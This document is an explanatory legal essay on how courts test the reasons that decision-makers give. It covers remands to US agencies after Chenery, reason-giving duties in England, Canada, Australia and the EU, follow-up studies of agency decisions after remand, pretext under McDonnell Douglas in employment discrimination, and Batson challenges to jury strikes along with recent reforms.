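The Supreme Court still relied on the presumption in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration had refused to let two companies sell e-cigarette liquids in dessert, candy and fruit flavors, saying their scientific evidence was not good enough. An internal memo from July 2021 had called the lack of a randomized trial or a long-term study a "fatal flaw", which was stricter than the agency's public guidance. The agency replaced the memo and told the Court that it had not relied on the memo when judging applications, and the Court presumed that this was true.

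The companies' main complaint was that the agency had changed its requirements after they applied. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons for the new policy and considers the interests of those who relied on the old one. The justices unanimously held that the agency had not changed its position on the scientific evidence it wanted, on comparisons between flavors or on types of device. They did not decide whether an agency must meet the same conditions when it departs from guidance that was never binding, as The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) points out.

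The agency had changed its position on one matter. It had told applicants that their marketing plans, which set out how they would restrict sales to keep new users away, would be "critical", but then did not evaluate the plans, "for the sake of efficiency". By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the agency no longer disputed that this was unlawful, but it argued that the error was harmless because it had since read very similar plans from other companies and refused them too.

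This argument raised the question of whether reasons affect outcomes, because the agency claimed that better reasoning would have led to the same decision. Judges face conflicting rules in such cases. Under *Chenery*, they should send a badly reasoned decision back to the agency, but the Administrative Procedure Act also requires them to consider whether an error did any harm. The Supreme Court said that a remand is unnecessary if the law required the agency's decision anyway, or if the error clearly had no bearing on it. But it also endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's 1969 view that courts should generally send a case back even if there is a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result. It left the lower court to decide whether this error was harmless. According to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation by one of the scholars the Court cited, this limited guidance was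 the Court's first extended discussion of the Act's harmless-error rule.

The later refusals are fairly good evidence, since they show how the same agency treated similar plans. They are weaker than a paired test because officials who have already refused one company may want to look consistent when they judge the next.

Other e-cigarette companies have since won on a procedural ground. In *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the Supreme Court had ruled out most complaints about the agency changing its position, but it set aside further refusals. The agency had promised to assess each application individually, yet it required evidence that a flavored product offered smokers more benefit than a tobacco-flavored one. The companies pointed to two internal memos that, they said, obliged staff to refuse any application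 without this comparison. The court held that the requirement was a binding rule, which the agency should have adopted only after public comment.

### Other legal systems

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so a challenger may first have to show that the authority had a duty to give them. In *Doody* (1993), prisoners serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had set the minimum time they would spend in prison. The House of Lords held that fairness entitled them to reasons. One argument was that a prisoner who does not know the reasons cannot tell whether the minister made an error that a court could correct.

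*Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*, the 2017 planning case in which Lord Carnwath discussed fairness, concerned more than 600 homes in a protected landscape. The council's planning officers had recommended a smaller scheme, but its committee approved the larger one without properly explaining why it rejected their advice. English courts treat reasons as inadequate if they leave genuine doubt about what the authority decided and why. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission, and the Supreme Court upheld that order because it thought merely declaring the council at fault would not be enough.

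The leading Canadian case concerns Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. Children born in Canada are normally citizens, except the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. The Registrar of Citizenship applied this exception to Vavilov and cancelled his citizenship certificate. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada found her decision unreasonable because she had not dealt with strong legal arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity. Canadian courts look for a coherent chain of reasoning that fits the facts and the law, and they expect more when the consequences for the person are severe. As under *Chenery*, they may not uphold a badly reasoned decision by supplying a better justification. They usually send the decision back, but here the Court saw nothing left for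 the registrar to decide, and Vavilov remained a citizen.

Australian judges have largely left it to legislatures to decide when officials must give reasons. In *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986), the High Court held unanimously that the common law gave no general right to reasons to a public servant who had lost a promotion appeal without explanation. Federal legislation, however, gives many people a right to request reasons. Where a statute requires written reasons, they must contain the findings on important facts and refer to the supporting evidence, as Brandes notes. A court can order an official to provide a fuller statement without overturning the decision. In a 2013 case about a medical panel, the High Court said that reasons must set out the panel's "actual path of reasoning". This comes close to a legal duty to give faithful reasons, though a court with only the written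 statement may be unable to tell whether it is faithful.

European Union institutions have a general duty to give reasons under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU's courts require institutions to explain their reasoning clearly and unequivocally. They treat missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was right, and can annul a decision for that defect alone. The institution may then be free to make the same decision again with a better explanation.

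## What agencies decide after a court rejects their reasons

Researchers who followed cases after an agency lost in court found that challengers often got a better result the second time. If officials used reasons only to justify decisions they had already made, they would nearly always repeat the decision with a better explanation, as the SEC did after *Chenery*. *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, 2015) reports that many people in Britain assume public bodies do this. A 2015 law requires courts in England and Wales to refuse a remedy where it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been much the same without the error.

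### What the follow-up studies found

In a 1990 study of US federal appeals courts, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that challengers obtained "major changes" from the agency in 40% of remanded cases. Creyke and McMillan, in *The operation of judicial review in Australia* (2004), found that the final outcome favored the challenger in about 60% of the cases in which the Federal Court had set aside an agency's decision.

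Bondy and colleagues found a higher share in England and Wales. They collected 502 challenges to public bodies that reached a final hearing between July 2010 and February 2012, and the claimants' solicitors completed questionnaires about 198 of them. Courts invalidated a decision in 43 of these cases, and the public body decided again in 34. The new decision favored the claimant in 30 cases and was the same in substance in four. Successful claimants obtained, for example, a larger care budget, a fresh inquest into a death in custody, and release from prison after a new parole review. These results come from the winning side's lawyers, who may overstate what they achieved. The researchers checked some answers against public sources, but only about a quarter of the public bodies' lawyers replied, mostly about cases their side had won.

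For *Remand and Dialogue* (2021), Walker and Saywell asked the government for the decisions that US immigration authorities made after federal appeals courts sent cases back. Officials had blacked out so much that research assistants had to match decisions to cases by comparing dates and facts. Of the 213 matched cases, immigrants won at least some of the relief they sought in 108 and lost in 44, including nine in which they failed to appear. The other 61 were still pending or had ended in some other way, such as closure. The results suggest that some judges were too pessimistic when they refused to send cases back for fear that the agency would find another reason to deport the person.

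The largest count is in *Disability Programs* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office. It covers about 57,000 disability claims that federal district courts sent back to the Social Security Administration between 1995 and 2005. The agency awarded benefits in 66% of them, denied about 30% and dismissed 5%. The administrative law judge who had refused a claim was generally the one who reconsidered it.

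| Study | Decisions followed | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuck and Elliott | US federal agency decisions after a remand | "Major changes" in the challenger's favor | 40% |
| Creyke and McMillan | Australian decisions that the Federal Court set aside | A favorable final outcome | About 60% |
| Bondy and colleagues | 34 new decisions in England and Wales | A new decision in the claimant's favor | 88% |
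| Walker and Saywell | 213 US immigration cases | At least some of the relief sought | 51% |
| GAO | About 57,000 US disability claims | An award of benefits | 66% |

The ranking means little, partly because the researchers treated unfinished cases in different ways. If all nine English and Welsh cases without a new decision went against the claimant, the share there would fall from 88% to 70%. If Walker and Saywell had counted only clear wins and losses, their share would rise from 51% to 71%. But even 40% is far more than one would expect if agencies merely rewrote their explanations.

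### Other reasons for a changed decision

A changed decision does not prove that the court's criticism caused the change, because agencies might also change some decisions if they reopened similar cases without any criticism. If they would award benefits in 50 of every 100 disability claims reopened without criticism, the court's criticism would account for only 16 of the 66 awards per 100 claims.

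The true number for disability claims is probably well above zero. A claimant's health can get worse during a long appeal, and a remand generally leads to a new hearing, where the claimant can present new evidence. Agency officials gave GAO this explanation, though they also said that the courts' written judgments helped administrative law judges decide more accurately. The award rate after remand was slightly below the 70% rate for all decisions by these judges. This doesn't show that the courts were irrelevant, because the 70% includes claims that were easy to grant, while the agency had already refused every claim that came back from court.

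Some judges may also award benefits to get rid of a case. Judges have told GAO that a refusal takes them much longer to write up than an award. For a cost estimate, Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, assumed that a quarter of the awards after remand go to people who are not disabled, because the judge wants to be done with a troublesome claim. If that assumption is right, the courts changed those outcomes for the worse.

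In the immigration cases, delay seems to explain less. The median wait for a new decision was 1.6 years for immigrants who won relief and 1.7 years for those who lost. If time alone produced the wins, the winners should have waited longer. This is weak evidence, since the authorities may decide strong cases faster. The authorities closed or terminated the cases of 34 immigrants after a median of 2.7 years. Delay probably helped many of them, because they had qualified to stay on other grounds in the meantime.

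Governments can also change between the two decisions. In 2009 the US Supreme Court told the immigration authorities to reconsider whether the law barring persecutors from asylum applied to people who had acted under duress. The case concerned Daniel Negusie, whom Eritrea had forced to work as a prison guard, and it was on remand for more than eleven years. In 2018 the immigration appeals board recognized a narrow exception for duress, in 2020 the attorney general abolished it, and in 2021 a new president's attorney general took up the question again.

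An agency sometimes asks for the remand itself. Revesz (2018), in *Voluntary Remands*, warns that courts routinely grant these requests even though agencies can use them for political ends. A new administration could use one to take back a policy it dislikes before a court has ruled on the original reasons. The Social Security Administration asks for a remand in about 15% of the disability cases that reach court, after concluding that it cannot defend its refusal of benefits. Since claimants file nearly 20,000 cases a year and courts send back almost 9,000, the agency may request about a third of the remands.

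A lawsuit can change a decision even when the court upholds it. Solicitors told Bondy and colleagues that claimants gained some tangible benefit in 41 of the 103 cases they lost, compared with 75 of the 95 they won. One council successfully defended its plan to reduce respite care for disabled people, but then kept providing the care.

### Which cases reach a court

Follow-up studies cover only people who won in court, and these people are not typical. Claimants take about 3% of administrative law judges' disability decisions to court, according to Gelbach and Marcus, and the government cannot appeal an award. In the immigration sample, more than nine in ten people had a lawyer after the remand, whereas an earlier study found that fewer than two in five people facing deportation had one.

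This selection could bias the results in either direction. Courts send back decisions they consider flawed, and an agency is probably more likely to reverse those than its average refusal. But public bodies often settle cases before a hearing. Earlier research found that housing and homelessness made up about a quarter of the challenges started in England and Wales, but only 2% of the final hearings that Bondy and colleagues studied. If councils concede their weakest refusals early, the ones they defend at a final hearing may be those they are least willing to change.

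Selection also makes it hard to learn much from agencies' win rates in court. If judges became stricter, agencies might take more care and challengers might bring weaker cases, so the win rate could stay the same even though the law had changed what agencies do. *Deference Realities* (2026) uses a theoretical model to work out what can still be learned from win rates. It finds no consistent link between agencies' success in court and how much deference the law required from judges at the time.

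District courts in some regions send disability cases back to the agency far more often than others, but claimants win at similar rates afterwards. In 2005, courts sent back 35% of the cases they decided in one judicial region and 78% in another. Between 1995 and 2005, the award rate after remand varied only from 62% to 72% across regions. If the courts with high remand rates were sending back weaker claims, fewer of those claimants should have won. In a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Gelbach and Marcus (2016) suggest that the agency decides claims less well in some places, so some courts receive stronger appeals. But the award rates would also be similar if claimants won about two-thirds of second hearings regardless of what the court had said.

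### Bad explanations and wrong decisions

Courts send cases back to agencies for legal mistakes, factual mistakes and poor explanations, and the reason for the remand affects what can be learned when an agency repeats its decision. If a court rules out a ground as unlawful and the agency still refuses the claim, that ground was not necessary for the refusal. This kind of remand works somewhat like a paired test, because it removes one reason and leaves much of the case unchanged. But if the court only asks for a fuller explanation, the agency can rely on the same ground again, so a second refusal is little evidence of whether that ground was the operative reason.

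Courts send many disability cases back to the Social Security Administration because the decisions were poorly explained. According to the agency's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the Court on Remands to SSA*, the most common reason in 2010, at 15.7% of all reasons cited, was that the administrative law judge had not adequately explained rejecting the opinion of a doctor who treated the claimant. Another 8.7% were that the judge had not discussed the right factors when assessing the claimant's credibility, and 6.7% were that the judge had not identified or discussed the treating doctor's opinion. District judges told GAO that they did not always think the agency's decisions were wrong, but that the written explanations did not always support them.

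The award rate for these cases alone would be better evidence about the duty to give reasons than the overall 66%. GAO did not report that rate, and it found the agency's records of why courts sent cases back too incomplete to be reliable. Walker and Saywell recorded six features of each immigration decision, but not the reason for the remand.

In one case, the immigration appeals board admitted that the court had sent the case back largely because the board had got the date of a conviction wrong. In another, it considered the court's criticisms and wrote, "we respectfully reaffirm our prior determination". The board discussed the court's reasons in 168 of 213 cases, and did so at length in 50. This suggests that it took the courts seriously, but an agency that only wanted to defend its original decision might also write a careful reply.

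The Social Security Administration responded to remands partly by trying to improve how its judges' decisions were written. In 2006 it introduced a tool with more than 1,600 decision templates. Members of the agency's Appeals Council thought the resulting decisions they had seen were better articulated. Templates that prompt a judge to weigh a doctor's opinion could change some results, but better-written refusals could also reduce remands without more people receiving benefits.

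### Whether fear of review stops agencies from acting

Court review takes time and money that agencies could spend on making better initial decisions. Gelbach and Marcus assumed that each remanded disability claim takes an administrative law judge as long as two new ones. They also calculated that the $38 million the agency paid toward successful claimants' legal costs in 2015 would have covered the salaries of about 240 more such judges. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, the value of correcting errors in court roughly equaled the cost. They still favor court review, because judges who see many appeals can identify recurring problems and press the agency to fix them.

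The drawback may be greater for regulations, because an agency can avoid review by not issuing them. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that American rulemaking had begun to "ossify". Agencies that expected judges to pick apart their reasons spent years on studies and replies to comments. They also left outdated rules in place and turned to informal guidance, which they could issue with less justification. McGarity blamed both the courts and the analysis that presidents and Congress demanded.

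Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described something similar in 1990 at the car safety agency from the *State Farm* case. After setbacks in court in the 1970s, the agency moved away from setting new safety standards and relied more on recalls, which courts were more willing to uphold. A recall fixes a defect in particular models, while a standard can make every new car safer. If Mashaw and Harfst are right about the cause, judicial review changed what the agency did as well as how it explained itself.

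Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the ossification argument on far more rules. In a 2010 study of federal rules from 1983 to 2006, they found that procedural requirements generally did not stop agencies from acting in good time. In 2012 they reported that the Interior Department issued many rules fairly quickly between 1950 and 1990, while courts were becoming more demanding. Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, replied that ossification mainly affects important and controversial rules, which are a small part of an agency's output.

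The Yackees have the better evidence about ordinary rules, but a department can issue hundreds of those quickly and still take years to issue a major one, such as the recent limit on fine particles. Data on how long rules take also cannot show how many rules an agency never started. Mashaw and Harfst's history offers evidence on this, but it covers only one agency, and the drop in new standards could also be due to changes in politics or in the problems left to regulate.

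## How courts decide whether an employer's stated reason is a pretext

In cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, US courts test an employer's stated reason mainly to find out whether it hides discrimination. Title VII forbids discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Most private employers may generally refuse someone a promotion for a poor reason, or for none, unless the law forbids that reason. Courts therefore can't overturn these employers' decisions just because the stated reason is poor, as they can with a government agency's.

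Few managers admit to discriminating, so most workers have to rely on indirect evidence. The Supreme Court set out a three-step method for such cases in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black civil rights activist, had lost his job at an aircraft maker and joined an illegal protest in which activists stalled their cars on the roads to its plant. When the company later advertised for workers, it rejected him because of the protest. The Court accepted this as a lawful reason but gave Green the chance to show that it was a pretext, and he eventually lost the case.

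### The three steps in an invented dispute

Suppose Lena, who is Black, has run the night shift at a warehouse for nine years and applies to become its operations manager. Carl, the site director, promotes Tom, a white colleague who has run the day shift for four years. Nobody tells Lena why, and she sues the company.

Lena must first produce enough evidence to suggest discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) lists the usual elements: she has a protected trait, she was qualified, the employer treated her badly, and someone without the trait did better. Lena can easily show all of this because the test only rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as a lack of qualifications. But if she proves these facts and the company offers no explanation, she wins.

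The company must then state a lawful reason, and Carl testifies that Tom interviewed better. Carl does not have to prove this. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a woman had lost her job in a reorganization that kept a man in her division. An appeals court required her employer to prove that its reasons were real and that the man was better qualified. The Supreme Court held that the employer only had to explain its reasons clearly, using admissible evidence, and that it could choose between equally qualified candidates.

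Unlike an agency under *Chenery*, an employer can defend its decision with a reason it first offers in court, perhaps years later. But that reason cannot rest on facts the employer learned after the decision. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper learned during a dismissed worker's lawsuit that she had copied confidential documents. The Supreme Court held that the copying could reduce what she recovered but could not have been why the paper dismissed her.

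At the third step, Lena tries to show that Carl's reason is a pretext. The company will probably ask for *summary judgment*, a ruling without a trial, arguing that no reasonable jury could find for her. To defeat that request, she needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find discrimination. At trial, she has to persuade the jury that discrimination is more likely than not.

### Evidence of pretext

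Lena's lawyer might begin by comparing the reasons the company has given at different times. Suppose Carl told a colleague in March that Tom had more experience, which was untrue. The company's first written answer to Lena's complaint said that Tom interviewed better, and Carl later testified that the job required budget skills. A jury could infer that the company was looking for a reason that a court would accept. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), the Fourth Circuit treated an employer's changing justifications as in themselves evidence of pretext. The company would reply that experience, interviews and budgeting were all part of one judgment about who would do the job better. Courts let employers add detail to an earlier reason, so an employer that says little at first has less to contradict later.

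Comparators can be stronger evidence. If Carl promoted two white supervisors after weak interviews, Lena can argue that interviews matter to him only when the candidate is Black. The Supreme Court recommended this kind of comparison in *McDonnell Douglas*, suggesting that Green look for white workers whom the company had kept or rehired after similarly serious offenses. Finding someone similar enough is difficult. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit required comparators who were similar "in all material respects". Carl can say that the earlier promotions were to smaller jobs, or that those candidates had better references. A worker in a small office may have no comparator. In November 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling against a Mexican American teacher who had not shown that his school treated teachers of other races better, according to Law360's *Justices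 Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit*.

Lena can also compare her qualifications with Tom's. In *Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006), two Black supervisors at a poultry plant lost promotions to white candidates. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's test that required a difference in qualifications to "jump off the page and slap you in the face". But longer service may not count for much if the employer values something else. *Court rejects race and age bias claim in promotion dispute* (Santiago, 2026) describes a man with 28 years at a company who lost his claim after an outsider got the job he wanted.

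The company's rules may help her too. Suppose its manual requires three interviewers and written scores, but Carl interviewed the candidates alone and kept no notes. This makes his account of the interviews harder to believe. Breaking the rules is weak evidence of racial bias if he ignores the manual for every promotion, but much stronger evidence if he followed it until a Black candidate applied.

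Statistics can show a pattern that no single decision would reveal. Suppose 40% of the qualified applicants for the company's last 30 management jobs were Black, but only three of the jobs went to Black applicants. If race made no difference, the expected number would be 12. The shortfall is about 3.4 standard deviations. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. But Lena's case depends on Carl's decisions. If he filled five of those jobs, all with white candidates, chance alone would produce that result about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The company-wide figures are persuasive, but they include other managers' decisions, and Carl's own record is too short to prove much.

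### What a false reason proves

An employee can prove that the employer's stated reason was false and still lose a discrimination case. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, had a satisfactory record until he got a new supervisor and superintendent in 1984. Within months they had suspended, demoted and dismissed him, citing violations of the rules. The trial judge did not believe these were the real reasons. Hicks was the only supervisor punished for his subordinates' violations, colleagues had got away with worse, and his supervisor had provoked the final argument to get him to make a threat. But the judge thought the campaign against Hicks might have been personal rather than racial, and ruled for the employer.

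In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a judge who disbelieves an employer's stated reasons may still rule for the employer. Justice Scalia wrote that Title VII punishes employers for discriminating, not for giving reasons a court disbelieves. Justice Souter objected in dissent that a worker would now have to disprove every innocent motive a judge might find in the record, including ones the employer had never mentioned. Hicks lost again when the case returned to the trial court.

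Some lower courts then required extra evidence of bias from workers who had already discredited the employer's reason. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000). The company had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for allegedly keeping bad attendance records. He showed that his records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had fired him because of his age. An appeals court threw out the verdict, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it. A jury may infer that an employer who gives a false reason is covering up discrimination, especially since the employer is best placed to know the real reason. The inference can still fail if, for example, there is clear evidence in the record of another, lawful motive.

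An example with invented numbers shows why both rulings make sense. Suppose 20 of 100 disputes like Lena's involve discrimination. Employers who discriminated give a false reason in 90% of their cases, and the others do so in 20% of theirs, perhaps to hide favoritism or avoid an insult. Then 18 false reasons hide discrimination and 16 hide something else, so a worker who proves the reason false has a 53% chance of being right about discrimination. If the employers who didn't discriminate lie 30% of the time, that chance falls to 43%. Proving the reason false therefore strengthens a worker's case considerably, but whether it is enough depends on how often employers lie about lawful decisions.

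In the census case, Secretary Ross's contrived reason was enough for the Supreme Court to send his decision back to the agency. A private employer has no general duty to give its true reasons, so proving that its stated reason was contrived is only a step toward proving an unlawful motive, such as discrimination.

### Honest mistakes

Now suppose that Carl says he rejected Lena because she failed a safety audit, and she proves that a different supervisor failed it. If Carl sincerely believed it was Lena, most courts will rule against her. Lawyers call this the *honest-belief rule*. In *Elrod v. Sears, Roebuck* (1991), Sears said it had dismissed a man because co-workers accused him of sexual harassment, but a jury found that it had dismissed him because of his age. The Eleventh Circuit overturned the verdict. It was willing to assume that the accusers were lying, because the legal question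 was whether the company's decision-maker believed them.

The rule follows from the purpose of Title VII. If Carl would have promoted Lena had he known the truth about the audit, his stated reason was false, but he did act on it, so he made a mistake rather than discriminating. Without a rule like this, judges could end up correcting ordinary management errors. But courts disagree about how careful the employer has to be. In *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), the Sixth Circuit required an employer to show that it reasonably relied on specific facts available at the time. Under that version, Carl would need to have seen a report about the audit, or at least to have asked someone about it.

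Critics object that the rule gives employers an incentive to be vague. If Carl says that Lena failed an audit, she can disprove it, and a jury may then doubt that he believed it. But if he says only that Tom was "a better fit", she has no fact to check and almost no way to prove that he is insincere. The Supreme Court did require in *Burdine* that reasons be clear and reasonably specific. In *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), the Eleventh Circuit explained that an employer might not meet this standard by saying that it disliked an applicant's appearance, but could meet it by adding that his hair was uncombed. A manager with a day to prepare could do the same for nearly any candidate.

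The legal scholar Linda Hamilton Krieger argued in a 1995 article, "The Content of Our Categories", that stereotypes can affect how managers notice, interpret and remember what workers do, so a manager may discriminate without knowing it. Carl might remember Lena's one awkward answer and forget three of Tom's. He would then honestly believe that Tom interviewed better, partly because of Lena's race. A test of whether the manager is lying will seldom detect this kind of discrimination.

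An employer may also be liable when the person who signed the decision honestly believed the stated reason. If Carl's deputy invented the failed audit to keep Lena from the job because of her race, the company may be liable even though Carl believed him. The Supreme Court adopted this principle in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about hostility to a worker's military service, and courts have applied it to Title VII claims.

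### *Ames* and the case against the framework

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's juvenile prison system. In 2019 it gave a management job she wanted to a lesbian woman, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts ruled against Ames because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously abolished this requirement, which five federal appeals courts had used. The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so the first step of a discrimination claim must be equally easy for everyone. It did not decide whether Ohio had discriminated against Ames.

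Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, criticized the whole three-step framework in the case. He argued that judges invented it without any basis in the statute and that it has confused them ever since. Courts first used it to organize the evidence in trials without juries, but they now use it mainly to decide whether a case should go to trial. Some of the Court's descriptions of the third step suggest that a worker must prove pretext to get to trial, when she should only have to show a real dispute about it.

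Thomas's best argument concerns decisions with several causes. Since 1991, Title VII has made it unlawful for race or another protected trait to be a "motivating factor" in an employment decision, even if the employer had other motives. So Carl's reason could be true, and Lena could still have a good claim if her race also counted against her. A judge who asks only whether the interview was a pretext would miss that claim. The statute even covers a factor that was not an operative reason. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages but has still broken the law.

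This is a surprising position for Thomas, who argued in the census case that challengers should have to prove the stated reason played no part in the decision. He can point out that Congress wrote the motivating-factor test into Title VII and put nothing like it in the Administrative Procedure Act. But his two opinions would affect people trying to prove a hidden motive very differently.

Three months before *Ames*, Thomas and Gorsuch had dissented when the Court refused to hear the case of a fire chief in Stockton, California. According to Religion Clause (2025), the city gave several reasons for dismissing him, including that he had attended a Christian leadership event on city time and in a city vehicle. The chief called this religious discrimination. Such a reason can be hard to classify, since the city could object to the use of work time, the religious content or both.

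The Supreme Court has continued to turn down requests to reconsider the *McDonnell Douglas* framework. In January, Gurrieri (2026), in *High Court Turns Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas*, reported on a request from a former medical school dean. Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* covered one from a dismissed career counselor in October. William Shelton also asked the Court to overrule *McDonnell Douglas*, or at least to decide whether a worker must disprove the employer's reason, in a petition described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2*. A refusal to hear a case does not mean that the justices approve of the ruling below. Thomas noted in *Ames* that the Supreme Court has never required lower courts to use the framework. In *Ortiz v. Werner Enterprises* (2016), the Seventh Circuit had already told judges to consider the evidence as a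 whole and ask whether a reasonable jury could find discrimination.

### How workers' claims end

Most discrimination suits end without anyone ruling on whether the employer's stated reason was true. Laura Beth Nielsen, Robert Nelson and Ryon Lancaster (2010) examined 1,788 federal employment discrimination cases filed between 1988 and 2003. Half settled early and about 8% settled later. Courts dismissed 19%, and workers lost another 18% at summary judgment. Only 6% reached trial, where workers won about a third of the time. Summary judgment for the employer was the most common outcome among cases that were neither dismissed nor settled early.

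Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab (2009) found that workers won 15% of the federal employment discrimination cases that ended in a judgment between 1979 and 2006, compared with 51% for plaintiffs in other civil cases. On appeal, employers got 41% of their trial losses reversed, compared with 9% for workers. Weak claims do not easily explain the difference on appeal, because a judge or jury had already found for the workers whose wins were reversed. But employers may settle the strongest claims, which would lower workers' win rate in the cases that reach judgment. These figures do not measure how often judges believed a false reason.

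### Lawyers' reasons for striking jurors

Courts use almost the same three steps when a lawyer is accused of removing prospective jurors because of their race. In most American courts, each side has *peremptory challenges*, which let it strike a person without giving a reason. At James Batson's burglary trial in Kentucky, the judge said that lawyers could "strike anybody they want to". The prosecutor used his challenges to strike all four Black people on the panel, and an all-white jury convicted Batson. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids striking jurors because of their race. If the circumstances suggest that a prosecutor did so, the prosecutor must give a neutral reason, and the judge then decides whether the strike was discriminatory. Later rulings extended the test to defense lawyers and civil cases.

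The second step, giving a reason, is even easier for a prosecutor than for an employer. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a Black man from the jury partly because the man had long, unkempt hair and a beard. The Supreme Court held that the reason does not have to be persuasive or even plausible at that step. The judge then decides whether to believe the prosecutor, and rejecting the reason means finding, in effect, that a colleague in the courtroom discriminated and lied about it.

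Judges rarely find that a lawyer's stated reason for striking a juror is a pretext for discrimination. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (Semel et al., 2020) reviewed 683 decisions on claims of discriminatory strikes by California's intermediate appeals courts from 2006 to 2018. The courts found a violation in 18, or 2.6%. In *State v. Saintcalle* (2013), the lead opinion in Washington's Supreme Court noted that the state's appeals courts had considered more than 40 cases since *Batson* and had never reversed a conviction because a trial judge wrongly accepted a strike. These figures omit strikes that trial judges blocked, and appeals judges defer heavily to the trial judge's view of a lawyer's honesty. They still suggest that a lawyer who offers a neutral reason is unlikely to lose on that issue on appeal.

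The exceptions tend to involve unusually strong evidence. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), a prosecutor had tried the same man six times and had struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have struck. At the sixth trial, he asked the five Black prospective jurors he struck a total of 145 questions and asked the 11 seated white jurors a total of 12. Few defendants have six trials to compare. Corrections can also take decades. *Eleventh Circuit Overturns 1990 Alabama Death Sentence Over Racially Biased Jury Selection* (Clarke, 2025) describes a ruling that came 35 years after the sentence.

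### Lists of presumptively invalid reasons

Washington's Supreme Court changed the test in 2018 by adopting General Rule 37. A judge no longer has to decide whether the lawyer is lying, and must block a lawyer's strike of a potential juror if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it. This observer knows that unconscious bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has kept people off juries.

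The rule also lists seven reasons that are presumptively invalid because lawyers have long used them to exclude minority jurors. They include having had contact with the police, distrusting the police, having a close relationship with someone who has been arrested, living in a high-crime neighborhood and receiving state benefits. A lawyer who wants to cite a juror's behavior, such as a failure to make eye contact, must warn the court in time for the judge and the other side to check. If neither confirms the behavior, the reason is invalid.

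California passed a similar law in 2020, which took effect for criminal trials in 2022 and for civil trials in 2026. It lists 13 presumptively invalid reasons for striking a juror, including the juror's clothes and unemployment. One entry is a comparator rule, which covers any reason that applies equally to someone from another group whom the lawyer did not strike. To overcome the presumption, the lawyer needs clear and convincing evidence that the reason is unrelated to the juror's group and bears on whether the juror can be fair.

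These lists leave fewer acceptable excuses, which should affect even a lawyer who does not care about honesty. Such a lawyer can still look for an unlisted reason, and experiments have shown that people easily find neutral reasons for striking jurors. The lists also block some sincere strikes. A prosecutor may honestly worry that a juror who distrusts the police will disbelieve an officer, and would strike a white juror for the same reason. The reformers accepted this drawback because strikes for that reason remove more Black jurors whether or not the prosecutor is sincere.

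*State v. Jefferson* (2018) is the clearest evidence that the new test changes rulings. A prosecutor had struck the last Black person on the jury panel. Washington's Supreme Court first applied the old test and found no basis for overturning the trial judge's decision to accept the prosecutor's reasons. It then applied a new standard, based on General Rule 37, to the same strike and reasons, and reversed the conviction. The court reversed another conviction under the rule in *State v. Tesfasilasye* (2022). These reversals were a change for appeals courts, since the court in *Saintcalle* had counted none in more than 40 cases.

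The reforms' effect on who serves on juries is much less clear. Lawyers may keep striking the same people but give different reasons, and appeal records don't include the strikes lawyers no longer attempt. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know the race of everyone lawyers struck before and after the reforms, including in trials that nobody appealed.

Justice Thurgood Marshall doubted in 1986 that judges could reliably detect false reasons, and wanted to abolish peremptory challenges. Arizona did so in 2022. Lawyers there must now persuade the judge that they have good cause to remove a juror.

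## When judges must explain their rulings, and what court records show

American jurors decide guilt and damages without giving reasons, but a judge who tries a case alone has to explain the result. Under the federal rules for civil trials, the judge must set out the facts and state the legal conclusions separately. In a federal criminal trial without a jury, the judge must state specific findings only if one side asks for them before the verdict.

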